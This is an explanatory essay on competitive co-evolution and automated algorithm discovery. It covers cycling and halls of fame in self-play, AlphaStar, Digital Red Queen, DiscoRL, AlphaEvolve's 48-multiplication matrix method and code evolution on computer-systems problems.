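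Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) borrows a remedy from nature, where some parasites are less deadly than malaria. It gives the highest fitness to tests that defeat many networks but not all, whereas the usual rule favours tests that defeat every network. If the ideal failure rate were three-quarters, a test that a quarter of the networks could pass would score higher than one that none could pass, and the networks that passed would earn some credit. The method helped in a simple model, and the results on sorting networks suggested it could help with practical problems too.

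When neither side of a contest pulls far ahead, the lead alternates between them. *PopuLoRA* (2026) applies co-evolution to language models, with "teachers" that set problems and "students" that try to solve them. For a while the teachers' problems are too hard, then the students catch up, and this repeats throughout training. The alternation is good evidence that both sides still have something to learn from, but weaker evidence that either is getting better in general, since a population that cycles through the same strategies would also produce it.

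### Going round in circles

Suppose there are four programs, A, B, C and D. A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. D wins 60% of its games against each of the other three. The table gives the win rates, counting a program's match against itself as half a win.

| | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
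| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If a search starts from A and always selects the program that does best against the latest champion, it first picks C, because C wins every game against A and D wins only 60%. It then picks B, then A again, and can repeat this cycle for ever without picking D, the only program with an edge over every rival.

Win rates don't show whether a search is going in circles. Each new champion beats the previous one in every game, which looks like the fastest possible progress, but after three rounds the search is back where it started. Win rates can also hide real progress. If two sides improve at the same pace, each keeps winning half its games. Biologists call this a Red Queen dynamic, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

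*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* distinguishes three kinds of progress that a rising score might reflect. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against past ones, and global progress is against all possible ones. The A, C, B, A search makes perfect local progress and no historical progress. Nobody can test a program against every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress by testing it against opponents from separate runs of the experiment, which it has never faced.

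Early attempts to evolve competing robots repeatedly ended in cycles. After some real initial progress, the populations kept abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies.

### Halls of fame and other remedies

One possible remedy is to score every program against A, B and C together. D then comes first with 0.6 and the other three tie at 0.5, as the last column of the table shows. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew used this idea in the "hall of fame" in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). The computer saves a copy of the best individual from every generation and draws opponents at random from the saved copies, so a candidate has to do well against old champions as well as recent ones.

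The archive helps only if it is varied. If it contains only A and C, C averages 0.75 and D still averages 0.6, so the search picks C. D has the higher average only when the archive also contains B.

Rosin and Belew also changed how much each win is worth. Under their "competitive fitness sharing", all the candidates that beat an opponent split one point. In the sorting example, only Z sorts the list 3, 2, 1, so it gets the whole point. All three networks sort 1, 2, 3, so each gets a third of a point. Over the six lists, Z scores 3 and X and Y score 1.5 each, compared with 6, 4 and 4 under a plain count. The rule protects a candidate that can do something rare, even if its overall record is ordinary.

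*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares a hall of fame with three alternatives, using simulated robots in a walled arena three metres across. Predators had to touch the prey as soon as possible, and the prey had to stay free. The weights of the robots' networks changed by the evolution strategies method of Salimans and colleagues. Each alternative had ten runs, and each run continued for 75 billion simulated steps. The researchers then played the champions of all four methods against one another, with these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

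| How the search chose opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Hall of fame | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive of up to 25,000, with weaker opponents removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| One archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| No archive, but a check against opponents not used in training | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The hall of fame came last, although its gap to the trimmed archive was not statistically significant. All four methods made global progress in the long run, but the hall of fame was slower and sometimes went backwards.

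The winning method has 80 individuals on each side. It copies ten of them and evolves the copies for 20 generations against ten opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and they replace the worst individuals only if they do better on this wider test. Unlike a hall of fame, the method checks for generalisation before it keeps anything. The method came from the same research group that ran the comparison, and the researchers say others should check whether the result carries over to other contests.

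A study of wind turbines complicates the case for training against all past adversaries. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, trained a program to steer two simulated turbines while a second program corrupted their sensor readings. In one version, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, while in another it trained against every adversary so far. The first version produced the best controller, which generated 7.9% more power than ordinary operation even under the worst attack. The other controllers in the comparison lost 32% and 39% of their power under their worst attacks.

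Quick and colleagues also saw the forgetting that theory predicts. By the fourth round, the controller ran the turbines poorly when nobody was tampering with the sensors, and it recovered only later. The researchers chose the best controller afterwards by comparing the controllers' average performance against all the adversaries that the same training method had produced. A search with no memory can evidently pass through an excellent solution, but recognising it requires a broad set of opponents. The study covered only two turbines and a narrow range of wind conditions, so its result is little more than a counterexample to "always keep everything".

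### Hide-and-seek and AlphaStar (2019)

The best-known contests of this kind took place in two 2019 projects that used self-play. Both showed that competition can produce sophisticated behaviour that nobody specified.

OpenAI's project was a game of hide-and-seek, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues describe in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Small teams moved around a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Nothing in the score mentioned boxes or ramps. The strategies came in stages:

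1. The seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in.
4. The hiders responded within another 10 million or so by locking the ramps out of reach.
5. After roughly 380 million games in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then rode the box to the shelter.
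6. The hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

The researchers had not expected box-riding, which was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the floor. Since a gain for one team is always a loss for the other, the researchers also had to measure progress outside the game. They retrained the agents on five separate tests of skills such as memory and building, and the hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better than the comparison agents on three.

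DeepMind's AlphaStar chose opponents in a more elaborate way, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The networks first learned to imitate recorded human games, then entered a "league" of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The main agents played partly against themselves and partly against the whole league, and they met difficult opponents more often. Under one of DeepMind's rules, an agent that beats an opponent with probability $x$ draws that opponent with probability proportional to $(1-x)^2$.

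Suppose the agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays about 1% of these games against the first opponent, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. Games against opponents it already beats would teach it little. If it starts losing to an old opponent again, that opponent's weight goes up, which helps keep the agent from forgetting how to beat it.

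The league also contained "exploiters". Some trained only against the main agents, to find weaknesses in them. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player, just as Hillis's lists didn't have to be typical. DeepMind reset the exploiters from time to time so that they would look for new weaknesses. The final main agents reached Grandmaster level, the game's top rank, and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

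Both projects trained their agents by reinforcement learning. People chose the networks' structure and the rule that adjusted the weights, and these stayed fixed during training while the agents' behaviour evolved. AlphaStar's league started from human play and produced new ways to play StarCraft, but it did not produce a new learning algorithm.

### Digital Red Queen (January 2026)

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar and colleagues at MIT and the Tokyo company Sakana AI used programs as competitors instead of trained networks. The programs compete in Core War, a game played in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and each can be up to 100 instructions long. Nothing in the memory distinguishes code from data, so a program can overwrite a rival's next instruction with one that stops it. Some programs scatter such "bombs" through the memory, some copy themselves, and some scan for the enemy before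 attacking.

A battle between $N$ programs lasts up to $T = 80{,}000$ steps. Let $A_i(\tau)$ be 1 if program $i$ is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it has crashed. The program's fitness is

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} \frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_i(\tau)}{\sum_j A_j(\tau)}$$

averaged over 20 battles with random starting positions. If three programs fight, and one crashes a third of the way through and another at two-thirds, their scores are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. A program thus gains from surviving and also from getting rid of others. It gains just as much when its rivals get rid of each other, which is one reason to check the winners in single combat afterwards.

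The specialists that evolved against fixed opponents together beat 89.1% of 294 human-written programs, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9%. Best-of-eight sampling reached 22.1% with a far smaller budget of eight attempts, compared with 294,000 iterations in all for the specialists.

In the main experiment, the list of opponents grows. Starting with a program $w_0$, the search evolves $w_1$ to beat it, then evolves $w_2$ to do well in a battle against both, and so on:

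$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\right]$$

Champions from earlier rounds stay unchanged. Within each round, a language model edits the programs, and MAP-Elites sorts them into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single slot for the best program so far, the search did clearly worse, especially in later rounds. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, because larger ones had not done significantly better in early trials.

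The researchers ran this from 96 different human programs and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs. A champion's generality, the share of these programs it beat or tied, rose over the rounds. The paper includes the code of one champion that beat 80.1% of the human programs outright. The researchers chose this champion as an example, so its score shows what the method can achieve but may not be typical. The human programs came from two public collections, which may not contain the strongest ever written.

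Kumar and colleagues also varied how many previous champions the list of opponents included. They counted a cycle whenever three champions beat each other in a ring, as A, B and C do in the table above. Extending the list from one previous champion to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77%.

Generality rose even with a history of one, contrary to what the A, C, B, A example would suggest. This may be partly because every round started from all the earlier champions, whatever the length of the history, so old programs were still available to build on after they were dropped as opponents. Perfect cycles may also be less common in Core War than in invented examples.

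Champions from separate runs came to behave more alike over the rounds, although their code remained as varied as before. This effect is weak and appears only in statistics over many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare it with the way insects and mammals evolved eyes independently. Champions within a single run also changed less and less, but the method partly guarantees that. By round ten, the newest champion is one of ten opponents, so adding it changes the test much less than adding a new champion did in round two.

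### What mathematicians have proved

Experiments like these don't show whether the choice of opponents or some incidental feature of the game explains the results. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) answer this question for one artificial game, which they designed to be simple enough for proofs but still hard to learn.

In each of the game's $n$ rounds, the challenger picks one of two questions and the responder answers it. The players swap roles only after a wrong answer, and whoever is the challenger after the last round loses. A perfect player knows the right answer to both questions in every round, but a single game tests only one of the two in each round. A player with a gap in its knowledge can win for a long time if its opponents keep asking the other question, so it needs varied opponents to expose the gap.

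Evolution also needs strong opponents. If a player knows every answer but one, and that question comes up with 20 rounds left, the player gets it wrong and becomes the challenger. It then loses only if its opponent answers the next 20 questions correctly, since any mistake swaps the roles back. An opponent that guesses will do that about once in a million games. Random opponents are as varied as possible, but they almost never beat a player that makes an early mistake, so selection cannot remove the mistake.

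Benford and Lehre prove that an evolutionary algorithm which scores its candidates only against random opponents will, with overwhelming probability, need a number of games exponential in $n$, the length of the game, to find perfect play. They also prove that a co-evolutionary algorithm very probably finds perfect play within a number of games proportional to $n^2 \log^3 n$, improving on the best earlier bound of $n^5 \log^2 n$. Doubling $n$ multiplies the new bound by a little over four, but squares an exponential bound such as $2^{n/8}$.

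The algorithm records what share of the population prefers each move in every position of the game, rather than storing a list of champions. It draws pairs of players according to these shares, has them play each other, and updates the shares based on who wins. A small random nudge keeps any move from dying out too early. The population learns the last rounds first, because mistakes there decide games immediately. Once most players handle the last rounds reliably, mistakes one round earlier begin to lose games, and learning works backwards from there.

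In experiments with six small games, the nudge cut the average number of plays needed for the artificial game from about 106,000 to 55,000, and two versions of the algorithm beat seven other co-evolutionary methods on every game. However, the proof concerns growth rates, and its constants are so large that it assumes a population of more than 100 billion even for short games. The experiments used populations of between 100 and 10,000.

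Two results concern how much a search should keep from one round to the next. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (2024) cites an earlier proof by Benford and Lehre that, on a certain class of games, no co-evolutionary algorithm can find the best strategies efficiently if it keeps only one individual per generation. The search that ran from A to C to B has this limitation. Lehre and Lin (2025), in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-Evolutionary Algorithms on Sparse Binary Zero-Sum Game*, found the same split on another game, where a large population with a low mutation rate succeeds and methods that evolve a single pair fail. Even the large population became inefficient when the mutation rate was too high.

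### Two sides that were not really competing

All of this assumes that the two sides' fortunes are linked. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, a different team from the one behind *Digital Red Queen*, found that an apparent arms race may lack any such link. They set two factions of language-model agents, Blue and Red, against each other in a grid world where agents could gather materials, build, steal and attack. Each faction followed a "constitution", a ranked list of rules in plain English, and evolution rewrote the rules. The score for each faction was

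$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C$$

where $P$ is progress on its own building projects, $V$ is the share of its members that survive, and $C$ is how often they attack their own side.

This formula does not reward harming the opponent. Red started with hostile rules and evolved for 30 generations against a fixed Blue constitution, and it improved its score by building. The correlation between the two sides' scores was +0.088, which is close to zero. It would be −1 in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

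The remedy was to select on the difference between a faction's score and its opponent's, $S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{opponent}}$. Suppose a raid lowers Red's score by 0.05 and Blue's by 0.20. Under the original score, the raid is a loss of 0.05 for Red, so selection discards the rule that led to it. Under the difference, the same raid is a gain of 0.15. When both factions evolved on the difference, the lead moved back and forth and averaged almost exactly zero over the run.

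In the public goods game, agents pay into a common pool, the game multiplies the total, and everyone gets an equal share, so each side's result depends on what the other pays in. One side, Blue, began as cooperators, and the other, Red, began as free-riders who paid in very little. Over 30 generations, Blue's score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and Red's from 0.18 to 0.78. Kumar, Singh and colleagues describe the pressure in this game as zero-sum, which is hard to reconcile with both scores rising. Blue punished free-riding, and Red apparently had to contribute enough to avoid punishment. The two sides adapted to each other because their scores were linked, but the outcome looks more like cooperation than conflict.

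The main results come from single runs with only two test games per evaluation, and the team's follow-up shows that using so few games can greatly affect the outcome. In the follow-up, Red's only aim was to lower Blue's score in the grid world, and the top mark was 1. With two test games, Red reached 0.87 by the fifth generation but then fell to 0.51, as lucky scores let peaceful rules return. With five test games, it finished at 0.83. The researchers also wrote a 20-line program by hand that sent each Red agent to attack the nearest opponent. That program wiped out Blue by the eighth turn and scored 1.

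## The view that machine search will overtake human design

In the last of those experiments, the hand-written program outscored the evolved rules. Such results do little to undermine the view that machine search will eventually win. Jeff Clune, who called for more work on AI that designs AI, expects hand-built systems to stay ahead in the near to middle term. He thinks learned systems will probably overtake them later and then pull far ahead.

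### The argument from computation

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes the general case for this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same sequence several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that uses much more computation for search or learning.

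In chess, the methods that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and shapes. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while methods that depend on human knowledge improve only when people learn something new.

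But people designed the winning methods too. They wrote the chess search, the statistical models of speech and the procedure that trains vision networks. Sutton recommends that researchers build in "only the meta-methods" and leave the discoveries to the machine. His examples show general methods beating specialised ones, but they leave open whether a machine could design the general methods.

Clune (2019) thinks machine search could overtake human design. In *AI-GAs*, he describes most AI research as a manual approach in which researchers first find the building blocks of intelligence and then assemble them. He lists more than 50 candidate blocks, from attention mechanisms to learning-rate schedules, and asks how many are still missing. The notable attempts he cites to assemble them combined roughly six to thirteen. Combining dozens or hundreds might take an effort like the Apollo programme,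 but academic research rewards small teams that publish often.

His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which would start from very little and learn everything it needed to produce general AI. It rests on what he calls three pillars:

1. The algorithm searches for the structure of the networks. Clune could already cite automated searches that had beaten human designs on ImageNet.
2. It learns the learning algorithms.
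3. It generates the environments in which the networks learn, along with the rewards that define success there.

Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. Self-play gives an agent better and better opponents, but the game stays the same, and no amount of self-play in Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry. It is also unclear how to score an environment generator. Clune borrows an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which someone tries to breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ scores. Every bacterium would score zero, so there would be no basis for selecting one over another.

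*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the idea for agents built on language models. The survey sorts research into three stages. In the first, agents evolve in response to each other. In the second, their tasks and feedback evolve too, but people still design the procedure by which the system evolves. In the third, which the survey calls emerging, the system revises that procedure itself. The survey's formula for the third stage has the system's ability growing without limit, but this only defines the goal and is not evidence that anyone can reach it.

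The case has four main premises, all at least partly empirical. The first, that computation will keep getting cheaper, extrapolates a long trend. The second is that general methods have overtaken hand-built ones once there was enough computation. Historical examples support this, but Sutton and Clune chose them, and neither counts cases that went the other way. The third, that general methods will also overtake hand-built learning algorithms, is a prediction that experiments can test.

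The fourth premise is that the process can work, because natural evolution produced human intelligence without a designer. This is Clune's best argument against anyone who calls the idea impossible. It doesn't show that the process would need a feasible amount of computation, and Clune says that natural evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation". Sutton's further claim, that the contents of minds are too complex for people ever to write down, is closer to philosophy. Clune's proposal to move research money towards AI-generating algorithms is a value judgment, which he would keep even if the manual approach succeeded first. He thinks his own approach is more likely to succeed first, but he is highly uncertain.

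### What would count as a win

For a machine search, overtaking human design could mean getting a better score with the same resources, producing something that experts would publish regardless of who found it, or producing a method that practitioners adopt. A result can easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

The Humies, a prize for evolutionary computation that rivals human work, apply tests of this kind. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin claim to meet two of the criteria in their 2026 entry, *ShinkaEvolve*. The entry describes one as a result better than the most recent human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty, and the other as a win in a regulated competition against people or human-written programs. ShinkaEvolve is a code-evolution system from Sakana AI, which took part in *Digital Red Queen*.

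For the first criterion, the entry's main example is the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 after proposing about 150 programs. Both gains over the human result are less than 0.1%, but they still count as records in geometry. On efficiency, the entry compares ShinkaEvolve with AlphaEvolve, which needed thousands of evaluations, but doesn't cover the effort behind the human record.

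The claim to a competition win rests on the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, where teams had 72 hours to map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints. Team Unagi came first. Its solver translated the maze into a logical formula and passed this to a standard program. ShinkaEvolve rewrote the translation in 320 trials for about $60, which cut the time to solve a 24-room maze from 127 seconds to 13 and made 30-room mazes feasible.

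The team used the evolved code in its submissions, so the code passes the adoption test on a small scale. It is weaker evidence that a machine beat people, because people built the solver and chose which part to speed up, and Lange and colleagues don't show that the team would have lost without the faster code. They also report that an improved version of a program would have placed second instead of fifth in another contest, but nobody entered that version.

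### DiscoRL and the rule that nobody wrote

The best evidence on the third premise, that hand-designed learning algorithms will be replaced as hand-made vision systems were, comes from reinforcement learning. Researchers there call the learning rule an update rule. DQN, a human-designed rule, trains a network to estimate future reward. The target for each estimate is the reward the agent has just received plus the estimated value of the next state. People found such rules through years of theory and trial and error.

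Google DeepMind researchers Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described a learned replacement rule, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. The rule is a neural network that reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent then adjusts its weights to move its outputs towards these targets.

In DQN, a person decides that the network should predict future reward. DiscoRL has the agent make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and training determines what they represent. Oh and colleagues found that some of them carried information about upcoming large rewards, and others about how random the agent's later choices would be.

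#### How the rule improves

The rule begins with random weights, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. A large population of agents shares the rule, each learning in its own environment. The training procedure estimates how well the agents do and calculates how a small change to the rule's weights would have altered their performance. This calculation works backwards through the agents' updates, and its result is called a meta-gradient. The procedure adjusts the rule accordingly and repeats.

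Take an invented rule with one weight, $\eta$, which changes an agent's only weight from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta + 2\eta$. Two agents start at $\theta = 1$ in different environments. The first scores $-(\theta' - 3)^2$, so it would do best with a weight of 3, and the second scores $-(\theta' - 1.5)^2$. If $\eta = 0.5$, both agents move to $\theta' = 2$ and score −1 and −0.25. The slopes of the two scores with respect to $\eta$ are

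$$-2(2 - 3)\times 2 = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad -2(2 - 1.5)\times 2 = -2$$

and their average is 1. With a step size of 0.05, $\eta$ rises to 0.55. Both agents would now have moved to 2.1 and scored −0.81 and −0.36, so the average improves from −0.625 to −0.585.

A Darwinian search would have copied the second agent, which had the higher score, and deleted the first. Here the worse agent had more influence on the rule because it had more to gain from a change. DiscoRL does replace its agents, but it does so regardless of score, after a randomly chosen lifetime of 20 to 200 million steps. The strongest result so far for machine-designed learning algorithms is therefore no evidence for selection by copying and deleting. AutoML-Zero, which did evolve learning algorithms, mainly rediscovered known ones.

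This doesn't weaken Clune's case, since he says many methods could do the job of natural evolution in his scheme. It also doesn't show that evolution would have failed. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between ways of learning such algorithms.

#### Results on Atari and elsewhere

Oh and colleagues first trained the rule on 57 Atari video games and called the result Disco57. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), an online summary of the *Nature* article, gives Disco57's Atari score as 13.86, higher than those of earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. Researchers usually scale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 1.

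To test whether the rule worked beyond the games used to train it, the researchers froze Disco57 and used it to train new agents from scratch on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to train either. The rules also worked for agents much larger than those used in training. Oh and colleagues describe the results as better than or competitive with the state of the art, so DiscoRL did not beat it on every benchmark. Performance rose with the number and variety of training environments, as Sutton would predict.

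Finding these rules took a lot of computation. Disco57 needed about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total, to reach its best form, and training Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPU cores for 60 hours. But Google only had to do this once, and anyone can now use the published rule. Comparing the rules at equal resources would require estimating what went into decades of human research on the older ones, and nobody has tried.

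#### Tests by other researchers

Two papers from late 2026 test Disco103 outside the conditions in which DeepMind developed it. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks and only 4 million training steps. For the Atari games, the agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The table gives mean final scores over five agents, and higher is better. The last column shows the scores for GREMLIN, a new rule that Gaspard trained.

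| Task | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN, from 2015, beat the learned rule on four of the six tasks. The lead on Seaquest is also small compared with the variation between agents. These results do little to refute DiscoRL, which was trained using image-based agents and lifetimes at least five times as long. But they suggest that someone with a small network and budget may still do better with an old human design.

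GREMLIN is also relevant to Clune's third pillar. DiscoRL learned from games that people had made, whereas Gaspard used sixteen "games" whose rules and rewards came from neural networks with random weights. The resulting rule outperformed its untrained starting point on all 26 games in the study, including the six above. A person still designed the family of random games and kept only those on which a version of DQN could learn something. DQN outscored GREMLIN on most of the games. The rule came from a single run that used 616 hours of processor time, so a larger run might do better.

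*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 in settings where an agent's partners are also learning. It compares Disco103 with MAPPO, a common human-designed method for training several agents together. Tuning two training settings raised Disco103's scores on two tasks by only 0.001 and 0.016, while it raised MAPPO's by 0.06 and 0.12, although MAPPO's second gain could be chance. A learned rule that works without tuning is convenient, but a comparison at default settings may understate what the human-designed method can do.

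#### Earlier learned rules

One predecessor of DiscoRL was *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper partly by the same researchers. It examined whether a machine could find alternatives to basic human concepts such as the estimate of future reward. Its system learned a complete update rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule then worked on Atari games.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) searched a narrower space. The researchers kept a human-designed framework for update rules and let the machine learn one function inside it. They then worked out what the learned function was doing and wrote their own formula based on it. The final algorithm is short enough for a person to read, and it is hard to say whether the machine or the researchers designed it.

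### Forty-eight multiplications instead of forty-nine

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a clearer case for evolution, because the system did select among programs. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If you treat each 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 grid of blocks, you can use his method on the grid and again to multiply the blocks, which takes $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

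The saving of one multiplication compounds when multiplying large matrices. A computer can cut each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, apply the method to the blocks, and cut again inside each block. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five rounds of cutting reduce the blocks to single numbers. Strassen's method then takes $49^5$, or about 282 million, multiplications, and the new method takes $48^5$, or about 255 million. In general, the number of operations grows as $n^{\log_4 48} \approx n^{2.79}$, compared with $n^{2.81}$ for Strassen.

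*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this a historical breakthrough and says that 49 had been the record for general number systems since 1969. Several other results limit the claim:

- In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a method that also takes 48 multiplications. It relies on $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but generally false of blocks, so it can't be repeated inside the blocks and its saving doesn't compound in the same way.
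- In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, needed only 47, but in a special arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$.
- In November 2024, half a year before AlphaEvolve's announcement, Igor Kaporin published a similar result for complex numbers, using a numerical method called least squares.
- Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, rewrote AlphaEvolve's method so that it needs only ordinary fractions. It works in every number system except those where $1 + 1 = 0$.

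Kaporin's result fits least well with the story that a machine broke a 56-year-old record. Dumas and colleagues mention it in a footnote as a similar earlier result. According to later work they cite, Kaporin's method differs from AlphaEvolve's and requires complex numbers. Both methods came from heavy computer search, but Kaporin chose his search procedure, while AlphaEvolve evolved its own.

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaTensor searched for algorithms by playing a one-player game, without using evolution. The game starts with a block of numbers that represents the whole multiplication problem, and each move subtracts a piece that corresponds to one multiplication. The player loses a point for every move and wins by reducing the block to zero. Any winning game gives a correct algorithm, and a game with fewer moves gives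 a faster one.

The 48-multiplication method clearly succeeds by the test of publication, since mathematicians have checked it and built on it, but its adoption is less certain. The version by Dumas and colleagues needs 315 further operations, mostly additions, for each set of 48 multiplications. On small matrices, these far outweigh the saving of one multiplication. The researchers say that an efficient practical program will need shorter sequences of operations and better use of memory.

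AlphaEvolve's results for other matrix sizes are good but mixed. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, the system tried 54 sizes, matched the best known result on 38 and improved it on 14, which leaves two where it did worse. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 7 matrix, it cut the number of multiplications from 66 to 63, a larger reduction than in its famous result.

In August 2026, researchers reported an advance on a more theoretical version of the problem. Mathematicians write $\omega$ for the smallest exponent such that the work of multiplying $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and they have been lowering its upper bound for decades. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes an optimisation program that computes such a bound in about five hours on one graphics processor. Working within an existing proof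 method, AlphaEvolve rewrote the program to lower the bound further, with each new version starting from the best solution its parent had found. The researchers then recomputed everything in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors as the source of the improvement.

### Eleven problems in computer systems

Finding one exceptional object can set a record in mathematics, but engineers more often need a rule that does well across many workloads. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested code evolution on problems of that kind in *Barbarians at the Gate*. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. No search cost more than about $20 or took more than 12 hours. The paper gives two different figures for four of the tasks, and the table shows both.

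| Task | Compared with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network measurements | published method | 9% better repair score |
| Compressing a model's weights | unpublished work | similar size, 14.2% worse on a measure of prediction |
| Moving data between clouds | published method | same cost |
| Spreading a model's load over processors | a leading AI lab's internal program | same balance, 2 or 5 times as fast |
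| Placing models on processors | published method | 18.5% cheaper |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | published method | similar quality, 3 or 3.9 times as fast |
| Scheduling database transactions in advance | simple greedy method | 20% or 34% better |
| Using spare cloud machines, one region | published method | 7% higher savings on average |
| Using spare cloud machines, several regions | the researchers' own adaptation of that method | 26% or 48% better |
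| Making a model's attention sparser | published method | 7% better on average |
| Organising a team of AI agents | existing system | 7% better on a programming test |

The search beat a published human method on five or six of the eleven tasks, depending on how one counts the team of agents. It tied on one and did worse on the compression task. The two largest percentage gains in the table, for scheduling and for several regions, were on tasks that had no published method for comparison.

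The case with one region is the most convincing, because the baseline came from a paper that won an award at a leading conference in 2024. Cloud companies sell spare machines for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any moment, and every restart wastes time. If a job is behind schedule, the published policy uses any spare machine it can get, even one that will be taken back within minutes, so the job may restart repeatedly and make little progress.

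The evolved policy tracks how stable the spare machines have been lately. If they look unreliable and there is still time before the deadline, it waits. It also widens its safety margin after costly interruptions. The search took 400 attempts, and the best version appeared at number 389. The evaluator used 30% of the recorded workloads during the search. The 7% figure comes from the full set, which apparently includes the workloads used to select the policy.

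For the load-balancing task, the search started from public code by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took 540 milliseconds to redistribute the load. An AI lab's engineers had already cut this to 19.6 milliseconds by replacing a slow loop with operations on whole tables of numbers. The evolved program was faster still, by a factor of five according to the paper's text and two according to its table. The engineers' improvement, a factor of about 28, was larger than either figure, although the search had to start from the slow version without using the engineers' version.

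Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because different students ran the searches with little tuning and the tools will improve. That is reasonable, but they did not extensively test which parts of the method mattered, so plain repeated sampling from the language model might explain some of the gains. The costs in the paper leave out the hours or days that people spent preparing each problem.

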